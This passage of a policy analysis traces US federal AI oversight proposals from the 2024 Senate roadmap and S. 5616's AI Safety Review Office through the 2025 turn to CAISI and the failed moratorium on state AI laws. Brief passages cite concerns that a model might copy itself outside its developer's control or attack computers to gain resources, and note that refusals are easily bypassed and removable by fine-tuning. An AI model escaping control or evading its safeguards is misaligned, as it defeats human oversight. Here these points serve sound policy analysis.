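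The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the roadmap. Its most definite proposal was to raise federal spending on AI research outside defense to at least $32 billion a year, but it was much vaguer about oversight.

The Senate leaders' roadmap encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and to hold back any that did not meet industry standards, which the industry would presumably write. It did not propose a law requiring companies to do either. It supported work on common methods for red-teaming and auditing. It asked the Senate's committees to work out when, if ever, the law should require an evaluation before deployment, which was the central question in every proposal for a federal overseer.

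The senators noted that people had suggested sorting models by compute, size or use, but they preferred rules based on capabilities, updated regularly as research advanced. Altman had preferred the same approach in May 2023 and had named two capabilities to test for, while the roadmap listed none and gave no numerical threshold. It also did not recommend a new agency. The senators stressed that existing laws already applied to AI and asked committees to look for gaps in them. They also left it to the committees to study how the risks of open-weight models differ from those of closed ones.

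Critics thought the senators had spent most of a year putting off a decision. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and other organizations published a rival "shadow report". The report argued that the country needed enforceable rules and that the closed forums had given industry too much influence. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, said the plan read as though Altman and the industry's lobbyists had written it.

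Schumer replied that AI was changing too quickly for rushed regulation. He said that he did not want to wait for one bill covering every aspect of the technology, and that the Senate would take up each subject as soon as a committee had something ready.

This has some merit, since committees do write most bills, and a single bill covering elections, copyright, jobs and weapons would have drawn opponents from all four fields. But Schumer published the roadmap less than eight months before the end of the 118th Congress, with an election in between, and as majority leader he knew how little floor time remained. A committee that started from the roadmap would have had to settle the scope, the threshold and the choice of agency in a few months. In practice, this favored bills that already existed. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists Schumer, Rounds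 and Young as sponsors of the Cantwell-Young bill, which suggests that three of the four senators behind the roadmap were content to start with a voluntary institute.

### The committee votes of July 31, 2024

The Commerce Committee had planned to take up some of these bills in May 2024 but pulled them from the agenda, according to the law firm DLA Piper. In late July, Cantwell, who chaired the committee, was still negotiating over them with Ted Cruz of Texas, its senior Republican. Axios (2024) reported that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, including one that would have replaced the entire Cantwell-Young bill.

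The committee finally met on July 31. It approved the Cantwell-Young, Thune-Klobuchar and VET AI bills by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). It passed the TEST AI bill in a block with more than twenty others, on subjects including sea turtles and hotel fees. The CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers access to computing power and data, was the only AI bill that needed a roll call, and it passed 19 to 7.

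There was more disagreement at the meeting than the voice votes show. In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz described a scheme, which he called regulatory capture, in which AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the result. He said the existential dangers were all theoretical, and that AI laws should be "incremental and targeted" to avoid giving China the lead.

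Hawley had also warned of capture in 2023, but he was talking about an agency with the power to license. The objection applies poorly to the Cantwell-Young bill, which gave the institute no power to keep anyone out of the market. A guideline that competitors may ignore does little to protect an incumbent. Cruz had a stronger argument, that the bills would extend the regulatory approach of Biden's executive order. Voluntary standards can become requirements if a later Congress, a court or a large customer adopts them. That possibility is a reason to debate what the standards contain, but a much weaker reason to oppose having an institute.

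Cruz also tried to amend the Cantwell-Young bill to rescind Biden's order. The committee blocked the amendment 14 to 12 along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). Axios (2024) reported in December that Cruz had proposed a ten-year moratorium on the order and that no other senator supported it. That is hard to reconcile with a party-line vote unless he offered two versions. If the 14 to 12 count is right, Republicans on the committee were already prepared to vote against the order that had created the institute, even as a bill to preserve the institute passed without a recorded vote.

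Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) describes several of the other amendments. The committee rejected Cruz's attempts to remove environmental impact assessments from the Cantwell-Young bill and to require congressional approval for technology agreements with foreign governments. It also refused to limit the Thune-Klobuchar bill to uses such as critical infrastructure and national security.

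Two of Cruz's amendments to the Cantwell-Young bill passed. One would have barred people with ties to large technology companies from working on AI policy. The other, which Cruz presented as a measure against "woke AI", would have required the president to forbid federal agencies to issue rules or guidance on matters such as equitable AI design. Both could have caused trouble for the institute the bill was meant to protect. A broad ban could have made hiring harder, as the conflict-of-interest rules in the licensing framework might have. The limits on guidance could have interfered with NIST's existing work on AI risk, which included fairness.

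### How the bills ran out of time

The committee acted just before the August recess of an election year. Another law firm, Mintz, thought passage unlikely from the start and guessed in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) that Schumer would try to attach the bills to legislation that Congress had to pass by the end of the year. The annual defense bill was the obvious candidate.

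In November, Republicans won the presidency and the Senate. With 24 legislative days left (Axios, 2024), they had little reason to bargain with Democrats when they could wait until January and control the agenda. Some still hoped to save the institute. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told NOTUS he was very optimistic, and Republicans generally seemed more hopeful than Democrats.

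Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, objected to several AI measures, and he and a few other Senate Republicans kept them out of the year-end bills, according to Axios. Schumer said that he and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had agreed to pass AI legislation before the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election, as Axios (2024) reported on December 18. This is Schumer's side of the story, though it fits what is known about Cruz's objections.

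Congress passed the defense bill that same day. Its AI provisions mostly directed defense agencies to start pilot programs and adopt more AI, and Mintz (2024) noted that they did little to regulate its use. Also on December 18, Cantwell formally sent the Cantwell-Young bill to the full Senate, four and a half months after her committee had approved it (The Lobby News, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, 2024). The other three bills reached the Senate calendar on December 17 and 18. None of the four received a floor vote, and all lapsed on January 3, 2025. Young planned to reintroduce his bill, and Thune and Klobuchar later returned to the subject in talks with Cruz.

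### Whether weaker designs got further

The licensing framework never became a bill, and the two platform-commission bills never received a committee vote. The self-certification bill and the bills for voluntary testing got one stage further, all winning committee approval with support from both parties.

But the weakness of a design is only part of the explanation. Cantwell chaired the committee that approved her bill, and Thune and Klobuchar both sat on it, which gave these sponsors advantages that Bennet and Warren lacked. Among the bills that passed the committee, the binding one advanced as far as the voluntary ones. Cruz opposed even a voluntary institute that placed no obligations on developers, using arguments that others had made against licensing.

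The Take It Down Act, a bill from the same July meeting that Cruz wrote with Klobuchar, also counts against the idea that weakness was what mattered. It requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI. That duty binds some of the largest companies in the world, yet the bill became law in 2025. It addressed a harm that people had already suffered, and its sponsor, Cruz, was the Republican best placed to block AI bills in the Commerce Committee.

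## The 2024 proposal for an AI Safety Review Office

On April 16, 2024, a month before the Senate leaders published their roadmap, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) sent them a letter about AI and weapons. They asked the leaders to include safeguards against catastrophe in any broad AI legislation, and attached a two-page framework for federal oversight. In December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan (D-New Hampshire) turned the framework into a bill that would have allowed a Commerce Department official to forbid the release of a frontier model.

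### The framework of April 2024

In their letter, released by Senator Jack Reed's office (2024), the senators acknowledged that AI might spread disinformation, worsen bias and threaten jobs, but left those problems to other legislation. Their framework covered four "extreme risks", namely that a model would help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. This narrow scope gave the framework a political advantage over the platform-commission bills, since few senators would defend a company's freedom to sell help with chemical weapons.

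The evidence in the letter is mostly about what future models might do. Rick Stevens, of the Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory, told a Senate committee in September 2023 that a small group with powerful enough AI tools could secretly develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The senators also cited a test in which a chatbot gave instructions for a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material, though the test's author admitted that the first answers contained information widely available online. The senators conceded more generally that a dedicated person, particularly an expert, could already find much of the material, but they worried that a single tool would gather it for people with no training. To assess that risk, officials should measure how much a model adds to what a person can do without it. The senators later wrote that comparison into their bill.

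The framework had controls at three points, starting with hardware. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report large purchases or heavy use to the overseer and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. An official could then ask why an unknown buyer was collecting enough chips for 10^26 operations.

A company would notify the overseer before training a frontier model. While developing it, the company would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from leaks and theft. The senators said only that developers "could be required" to report regularly on these measures.

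The developer would need a license before deploying the model. The licensing evaluation could consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. Licenses would come in tiers. A low-risk model could qualify for open-source release, while the developer of a riskier one might have to restrict it to vetted customers or to limited public use.

The tiers dealt with a problem that Blumenthal and Hawley's framework did not address. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and that training stays in place while the model runs on their own servers. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove it quickly and cheaply with a little more training, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) pointed out in its reply to the senators. The same model might therefore be acceptable as an online service but dangerous to release for download.

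Romney and his colleagues also proposed a much narrower licensing rule than Blumenthal and Hawley had. They proposed a compute threshold, licenses for individual models and limited grounds for refusal, which would have given officials far less room to delay a harmless model. Senator Jack Reed's office wrote in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that the plan applied only to models that nobody had developed yet.

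### Which department should house the overseer

The senators offered Congress four options for the overseer. One was a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. It could draw on specialists from each agency and keep the agencies informed of one another's work. Another was the Commerce Department, which could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that controls exports of advanced chips.

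The Energy Department had experience with supercomputers, a network of national laboratories and long practice in handling classified information. Clearances matter especially in testing a model's nuclear knowledge, since an examiner without one may be unable to judge whether an answer about a weapon is right. The argument for the last option, a new agency, was that the risks were new and did not fit neatly into any existing agency's jurisdiction.

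In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University's Center for Global Affairs, objected to two of the options. He argued that Commerce and NIST do not work as oversight agencies and would need new powers from Congress. That description is fair for NIST, but Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security already licenses exports, and Congress would have had to pass a statute for any of the four options. Reese called a new agency "an extreme step" that would add a layer of approval for the military and the intelligence agencies. He preferred the Homeland Security office that deals with weapons of mass destruction. Its staff know the weapons, but they would have had to learn how to test AI models, and cyberattacks fall outside their specialty.

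The senators chose Commerce and added part of the interagency option. S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The president would have nominated an under secretary to run it, subject to Senate confirmation. The nominee would have needed expertise in national security, though not in AI. Eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more.

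The bill would have let the under secretary hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on pay and dismissal. This would have helped the office compete with AI companies for staff, a problem the 2023 licensing framework did not address. The bill also required the staff to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The under secretary could have added chemistry, which the list omits even though chemical weapons are among the dangers the office was supposed to prevent.

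Senator Maggie Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, compared the new evaluations to those of CFIUS. The resemblance is loose, because the under secretary alone would decide whether to prohibit a model and how much to involve the other agencies in a review. This would make it clear who was responsible for a bad decision, but a single political appointee could leave the office's main power unused.

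The bill authorized $50 million for the office but did not say how many years the money should last. Congress would still have had to provide the money through a separate appropriations law. If each of the 50 special employees cost $300,000 a year in pay and benefits, they would use $15 million annually, before any spending on computing. The full $50 million is less than the $69 million that Jack Clark estimated for the computing needed to train a single model with 10^26 operations. An office of this size could have assessed developers' tests but not repeated many of them.

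### Which models and developers the bill would have covered

To be covered, a model had to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, be either broadly capable or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities, and be "accessible to users in the United States".

By Epoch AI's count, no model met the first condition when the senators introduced the bill, and Grok-3 met it two months later. The bill applied the same threshold to specialized biological models. This threshold was a thousand times higher than the one Biden's order set for such models, so the bill would probably not have covered the small biological models that worry some researchers more than chatbots do.

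At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce was to recommend changes to the definition, based on whether models had become capable of posing the listed risks. The Secretary could only recommend, and Congress would have had to pass another law. MIRI had asked for an overseer that could change the number itself. It cited research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. Two years contain three such halvings:

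10^26 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1.25 × 10^25

By the time the first recommendation was due, a developer could therefore match the weakest covered model with one-eighth of the computing power and would have no obligations to the office.

The definition of a developer, by contrast, is too broad. It includes anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, meaning anyone who trains a finished model further for a particular purpose. A hospital that downloaded a very large open-weight model and fine-tuned it to summarize patients' notes would count as a frontier developer and have to meet federal standards for security and red-teaming. It could owe up to $1 million for each day it failed to meet them. The senators declared elsewhere in the bill that new rules should not keep out new entrants, but this would not have exempted the hospital. A sentence excluding fine-tuning below a set amount of compute would have solved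 the problem.

### Data centers, chip sellers and cloud companies

The hardware rules in the bill differ from those in the framework. In place of reports on large purchases of computing power, the owner of a "covered data center" would report the facility's location and the owner's name. A data center qualified if its machines had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, the figure in Biden's order. At full speed, such a facility reaches the model threshold in

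10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

Real training runs are slower. At 40 percent of the maximum, the rate Clark assumed, training a covered model would take about 29 days, so the office's list would consist of facilities that could train one within about a month. The office would know where these facilities were, but owners would not have to report who was renting the machines or what the renters were training. Biden's order had also asked for each cluster's total computing power, which the bill left out.

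The machines also had to be "physically co-located". A company with four sites in different cities, each capable of 3 × 10^19 operations a second, would exceed the threshold in total. If it could run all four as one, it would reach 10^26 operations in under ten days. Read literally, the bill would not have required the company to report any of them. The same definition mentions fast networking, which the senators may have meant to close this gap, but the wording is unclear.

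The bill would require cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips to follow "know-your-customer" standards, similar to banks' rules against money laundering, when they dealt with foreign persons. They would record each customer's name and internet address, where the customer would use the product, and who ultimately owned the customer. They would also identify and report customers or transactions that might endanger national security. The bill defined the chips by export-control category, so companies that already checked those categories before shipping abroad would know which products counted.

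A foreign adversary could have avoided the checks by setting up an American company. The bill counts any company organized under American law as a United States person, whoever owns it. A foreign laboratory could have registered a subsidiary in Delaware and rented computing through it, and the standards would not have required the cloud company to find out about the parent. The standards should require cloud companies to ask who owns a customer before deciding whether it is foreign, rather than only after establishing that it is.

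The bill also dropped the framework's requirement that developers give notice before training. Developers would instead have reported on how they were carrying out two sets of standards. The office would have written one set, on red-teaming and other ways to reduce the listed risks during training, including the choice of training data. A developer might leave out papers on how to make a virus more contagious. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would have written or selected the other set, to protect model weights from theft. The reports would probably have revealed that a new model was on the way, but the bill let regulators decide when the reports were due.

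### The evaluation and the review

The Review Office would have had a year from the bill's enactment to design an evaluation, which the developer would run on its own model. Hassan's office called this a "take-home test". The bill added radiological weapons, such as dirty bombs, to the four risks in the senators' framework, and prohibited the Review Office from requiring tests for anything else.

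The test had to compare the model with a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create one of these threats without access to a covered frontier model. Suppose that 100 volunteers with an internet connection and smaller AI models try a harmless laboratory-planning task in place of a dangerous one, and 10 succeed. Another 100 have the same tools and the new model, and 25 succeed. The new model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, to two and a half times the baseline.

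The choice between those two ways of counting would have mattered. If a model raised the success rate from one person in a thousand to five in a thousand, the increase would be 0.4 percentage points, but five times as many people would succeed. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the relative increase seems the better measure. The bill left the office to choose between them and to decide how much added risk was too much.

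The comparison also excluded other covered models, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor had already released a similar one. This was sensible, because otherwise each release would loosen the standard for the next. But the baseline still included smaller models, which the bill did not cover. As those improved, people could do more without a frontier model, so a frontier model would appear to add less even if it was just as dangerous as before.

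The developer would send the office its results and a written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The under secretary could then decide whether to start a review. Reviewers would use a standard rubric to judge whether the model had enough safeguards, and could ask for any additional materials they thought necessary. The bill does not list running the model as a step in the review, so a reviewer who wanted to test it would have had to argue that access to the model counted as "materials".

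The office would have to finish its review within 90 days of accepting the notice. The under secretary could prohibit deployment after finding "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, but would have to explain why. The developer could request a re-review, which the office would have to grant, and could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

### One model from training to appeal

In the example below, the bill becomes law on January 2, 2025, and the office meets every deadline. The events are invented, but the time limits come from the bill.

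- **January 2, 2026:** The year allowed for preparation ends. The office has issued its standards, evaluation and regulations.
- **March 2:** A developer starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in a data center that just meets the reporting threshold. The standards apply from this day, because the bill treats anyone who takes steps to begin such a run as a developer.
- **March 31:** At 40 percent of full speed, the run passes 10^26 operations.
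- **April 29:** Training ends.
- **June 1:** The developer, having run the evaluation, sends in the results and its notice.
- **June 8:** The office accepts the notice and decides to review the model. It has until September 5 to finish.
- **September 4:** Reviewers conclude that users can easily get around the model's refusals, and that it helps novices too much with biological weapons. The under secretary now has five days to notify the developer.
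- **September 9:** The under secretary prohibits deployment and sends an explanation.
- **October 1:** The developer adds a filter that screens the model's answers and asks for a re-review. The office has until December 29 to complete it, and until January 3 to report the result.
- **January 4, 2027:** The office has refused again, and the developer appeals to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to decide.
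- **April 4:** The Secretary confirms the prohibition.

The process has taken ten months from the developer's notice. The bill did not require a re-review before an appeal, so a developer wanting a faster answer could have appealed on September 9 and received one by December 8.

If the developer released the model anyway, anyone who did so knowingly could go to prison for up to ten years, and the company could be fined up to $1 million a day. The largest technology companies could afford the maximum of $365 million a year, so the threat of prison would probably do more to deter their executives.

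### What the drafting left open

A developer might have released a model without waiting for the review. The bill made it illegal to deploy a model that the under secretary "has" prohibited, and no clause barred release during a review. The developer first had to evaluate the model, submit the results and give notice, but it could have done all three one day and released the model the next. Releasing it early would not have risked prison, which was the penalty only for defying a prohibition.

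This might not have mattered much for a model on the developer's own servers. The bill defines deployment to include providing access, so a later prohibition could plausibly have required the company to shut the service down. If the developer had released the weights openly, thousands of people would already have had copies by the time the prohibition was issued.

The senators surely intended developers to wait, since they called the procedure a "pre-deployment review". The Secretary could have issued regulations on the timing of notices, and a rule requiring notice 95 days in advance would have covered both the review and the five days for reporting its result. Such a rule would probably have survived a challenge, though a developer could have argued that Congress had forbidden only the release of prohibited models. Putting the waiting period in the statute would have been safer.

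The phrase "accessible to users in the United States" caused a more basic problem. A model that nobody outside the company can use may not be accessible to "users", in which case it would not be a covered model before release. The developer would then have no duty to evaluate it until after release, too late for a pre-release review. The security standards would not apply during training either, even though the weights of an unreleased model are a valuable target for theft.

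A court would probably have avoided a reading that made most of the bill pointless. It could have treated the developer's own employees as users, or taken the phrase to include models that a company plans to offer to Americans. But courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly, and the definition would have determined who could go to prison. A developer that kept a powerful model for internal use, or sold it only abroad, would have had an even stronger argument that the bill did not apply. The April framework had no such condition. The senators could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "is, or is intended to be, accessible".

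Hassan's office also promised that the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval", as did Senator Angus King's office in *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024). S. 5616 does not contain those words, but it favored release in practice because a developer could go ahead with a model unless the under secretary acted to stop it. Under a licensing system, a developer could not have proceeded without an answer to its application.

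A legal presumption would have gone further by requiring officials to prove, to a stated standard, that a model was too dangerous, but the bill contains no such standard. Its deadlines were also less binding than they appeared. The 90 days began only when the office "accepted" a notice, and the bill set no time limit for accepting one. The five days for announcing a prohibition ran from the actual end of a review, so the under secretary could arguably have finished a review late and still prohibited the model.

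### Supporters and critics

Groups that had campaigned for AI safety laws welcomed the bill. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said the bill offered a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation". He said businesses would like the presumption of approval and the 90-day deadline. He also described the fines as applying to known violations, but only the prison sentence required that a person act knowingly, so a company could have been fined for breaking a rule by accident.

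Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a major step forward and a launchpad for the next Congress. In the group's announcement, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie wrote that the office would "evaluate and test" models and guard against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. This overstated the office's powers. Under the bill, developers would run the evaluation, and the office could not require tests of misalignment as such.

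MIRI had asked for such tests in May. It welcomed the framework as one of the first in Congress to address extreme risks directly, but objected that the senators had considered only people misusing AI. A highly capable model might cause a catastrophe even when everyone using it meant well, for example by attacking other computers to get more resources or by copying itself to a machine outside its developer's control. Since this could happen during training or internal use, MIRI wanted evaluations at those stages as well as before deployment.

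The bill's cyber category might have covered part of the risk of losing control of a model, because a model that breaks into computers on its own is also a hacking risk. But the test would have measured what a person could do with the model's help, so a developer could have passed it without checking what the model would do unprompted. The office would also have studied unforeseen risks and reported on them to Congress every two years, so it could have warned about loss of control even though it would have had no power to test for it.

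MIRI also asked for outside audits of both safety and security, so that AI companies would not be evaluating themselves. The senators adopted this only in part. Under their bill, the developer would run the safety tests and the office would evaluate the results. The office could set up ways to verify a developer's security measures, but the bill did not require an outside examiner to repeat the safety tests. This is a serious weakness, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. MIRI noted that researchers had no reliable way to tell whether a test had brought out everything a model could do. A company that would rather not find a dangerous capability could follow the instructions exactly and still miss it.

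IBM opposed this kind of oversight altogether. Chris Padilla, its vice president for government and regulatory affairs, told reporters that the government should make developers and users legally liable for the harm they cause, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). He also argued that a large community examining an open model would find dangers better than one company studying its own. Liability is a reasonable answer to many harms, but a court can only award damages after an attack, and no company could pay for an epidemic. Outside experts may well find more faults in an open model, but they would find them after release, when people who want to build weapons also have the model.

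Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security and a former Pentagon official, argued in a report that Roll Call quoted that AI develops faster than policy. He said waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. His argument supports building an office and writing tests in advance. It gives weaker support for the power to prohibit, which officials should use only when they can trust the tests.

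The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, later criticized a different plan in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. It argued that developers with full access to their own models cannot eliminate false answers, so a government program can hardly certify a model as safe. This argument applies only weakly to S. 5616, because the office would have judged a few specific dangers against a baseline, without certifying that a model was accurate or safe in general.

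Still, the public might well have taken a completed review as a sign that the model was safe. Daniel Christman, a co-founder of the AI security firm Cranium, told PYMNTS in April 2024 that people could easily bypass the existing safeguards on widely available language models. A rubric that gave credit for such safeguards would have passed models that a determined user could misuse. The tiered license would have let officials approve such a model for vetted customers and forbid its release for download. The bill, however, mentioned only prohibiting deployment and gave no express power to attach conditions, so an under secretary with doubts about a useful model might have had to either block it entirely or let anyone have it.

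Prohibitions would also have led to lawsuits. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal paper on restricting dangerous models, warns lawmakers to prepare for challenges under the First Amendment and administrative law. A developer that wanted to publish its weights could have argued that the government was suppressing speech. The explanation and the appeal would have helped the office show that it had acted fairly, but would not have settled the free-speech question.

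*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. If the senators had taken this approach, a company's duties would not have depended on whether its unreleased model had "users", and the hospital would have been in no danger. However, a law that applied only to large companies could miss a small one with an unusually dangerous model, so Congress might still have needed some test of the models.

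### Two weeks in the Senate

In June 2024, Roll Call asked Romney whether his proposal could pass that year. He thought it unlikely "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election. The senators introduced the bill on December 19, the day after Congress passed the annual defense bill, which was the last obvious bill to which AI legislation could have been attached. Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists only two actions on the bill, both on December 19. The Senate received it and sent it to the Commerce Committee.

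The bill lapsed on January 3, 2025, 15 days after its introduction, without a hearing or a vote. The sponsors must have expected this. Romney described the bill as a starting point for Congress and the incoming administration, and the Center for AI Policy called it a blueprint for 2025. But Romney had not run for another term and left the Senate the day the bill lapsed. Reed, Moran, King and Hassan stayed, but none appears to have reintroduced it in the next Congress.

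## The turn against federal AI rules in 2025

Romney had called his bill a starting point for the incoming administration, but during 2025 the administration ended the only federal reporting requirement for frontier developers and kept federal testing voluntary. It also backed a campaign to stop states from writing their own rules. The campaign failed twice in Congress, and it changed the purpose of federal safety bills.

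### The end of the reporting duty

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20 by signing the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order is 59th on the list, between one on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump attacks diversity programs, border policy and climate rules, but he gives no reason for revoking the AI order.

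Three days later, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three of his advisers were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that obstructed the new policy, and to grant every available exemption from any they could not undo immediately.

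After that, the regulation that Commerce had proposed in September 2024 to carry out the reporting duty was unlikely to be adopted. The law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains that developers training models with more than 10^26 operations would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. Officials could therefore have learned of a training run months before it began. They could also have asked follow-up questions, according to another law firm's summary, Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

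Steptoe notes that the proposal was based mainly on Biden's order and the Defense Production Act. After Trump revoked the order, Commerce no longer had an instruction to finish the regulation, and it appears not to have issued a final version. Trump could not revoke the Defense Production Act because it is a statute, so a later president could try to use it to demand the same reports.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

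The AI Safety Institute continued for more than four months after Biden's order was revoked. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint is odd, since no developer had to follow the institute's guidelines or sign an agreement with it.

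Much of the work stayed the same. The U.S. Department of Commerce said CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and conduct unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors and other hidden behavior in the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

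Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it as keeping the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition.

The list of tasks supports MacKenzie on testing for weapons and hacking, which CAISI could continue much as before. Carvao's argument is stronger on risks that nobody has yet demonstrated. The examples do not include a model that deceives its developers or escapes their control, and if officials wait for a demonstration, it may come from a model that has already been released. Commerce also wanted the renamed CAISI to be industry's main point of contact in the government, which can conflict with its testing. A company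 is less likely to volunteer its next model if CAISI has just published embarrassing results about its last one.

In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan's approach as deregulatory, with business opportunities for developers and data centers. Yet the plan also says that the most powerful models might soon bring new dangers in cyberattacks and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with" the developers, assess Chinese models, and help other agencies learn to run evaluations. It also calls for the government to recruit leading AI researchers for this work.

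The plan thus adopted much of the case for federal evaluators but gave them no right to see a model. The Commerce Department, where Romney and his colleagues had wanted to put an official with the power to prohibit a release, would still have to ask developers for access.

### The moratorium in the budget bill

With federal duties gone, AI companies worried about state rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. People called this a moratorium because the bill put no federal rules in place of the state laws.

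The budget bill appealed to supporters of preemption because a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate and opponents cannot filibuster it. Republicans could therefore pass preemption without offering Democrats anything. But each provision must have more than an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state AI laws would have struggled to meet that test.

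Ted Cruz, by then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. Under the Senate version, a state that regulated AI could not draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). An equal split among fifty states would give each $10 million, which California could easily have given up to keep its laws. But the fund was part of a much larger federal broadband program, and some Republicans feared for their states' internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Others thought their states already had good AI laws.

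Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of them. She had been especially concerned about children's safety online and consumer privacy, and her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports that she negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws.

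Critics pointed out that, despite the exemptions, a state could still lose the ability to enforce a rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. For example, a law requiring chatbots to check users' ages might have qualified as a child-safety law and still failed that test. Blackburn concluded that there were problems with the language and abandoned the deal.

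By then the opposition included Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators as well as Democrats. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill* reports that more than 260 state lawmakers signed a letter urging Congress to vote no. Republican governors were partly defending state power, because Congress would have kept the states from regulating AI for years without regulating it itself.

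The Congressional Record (2025) for June 30 shows how quickly the deal collapsed. The majority leader, John Thune, listed the amendments that senators would offer that night, starting with the Blackburn-Cruz compromise and then one by Blackburn alone. Cruz called up the compromise but later withdrew it. Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, now the committee's senior Democrat, on an amendment to remove the whole provision, section 40012, according to the text printed by the U.S. Senate.

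The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 in the early hours of July 1. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), a copy of the official record of actions, lists this as record vote 363. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who also opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against.

The Senate was far less united than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium after the compromise collapsed, though he had not changed his mind about state laws. Many Republicans who voted with him could still support preemption in a different bill. But the vote showed that a moratorium without accompanying federal rules could not pass the Senate, even in a bill that needed only a majority.

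### Cruz's alternative: waivers

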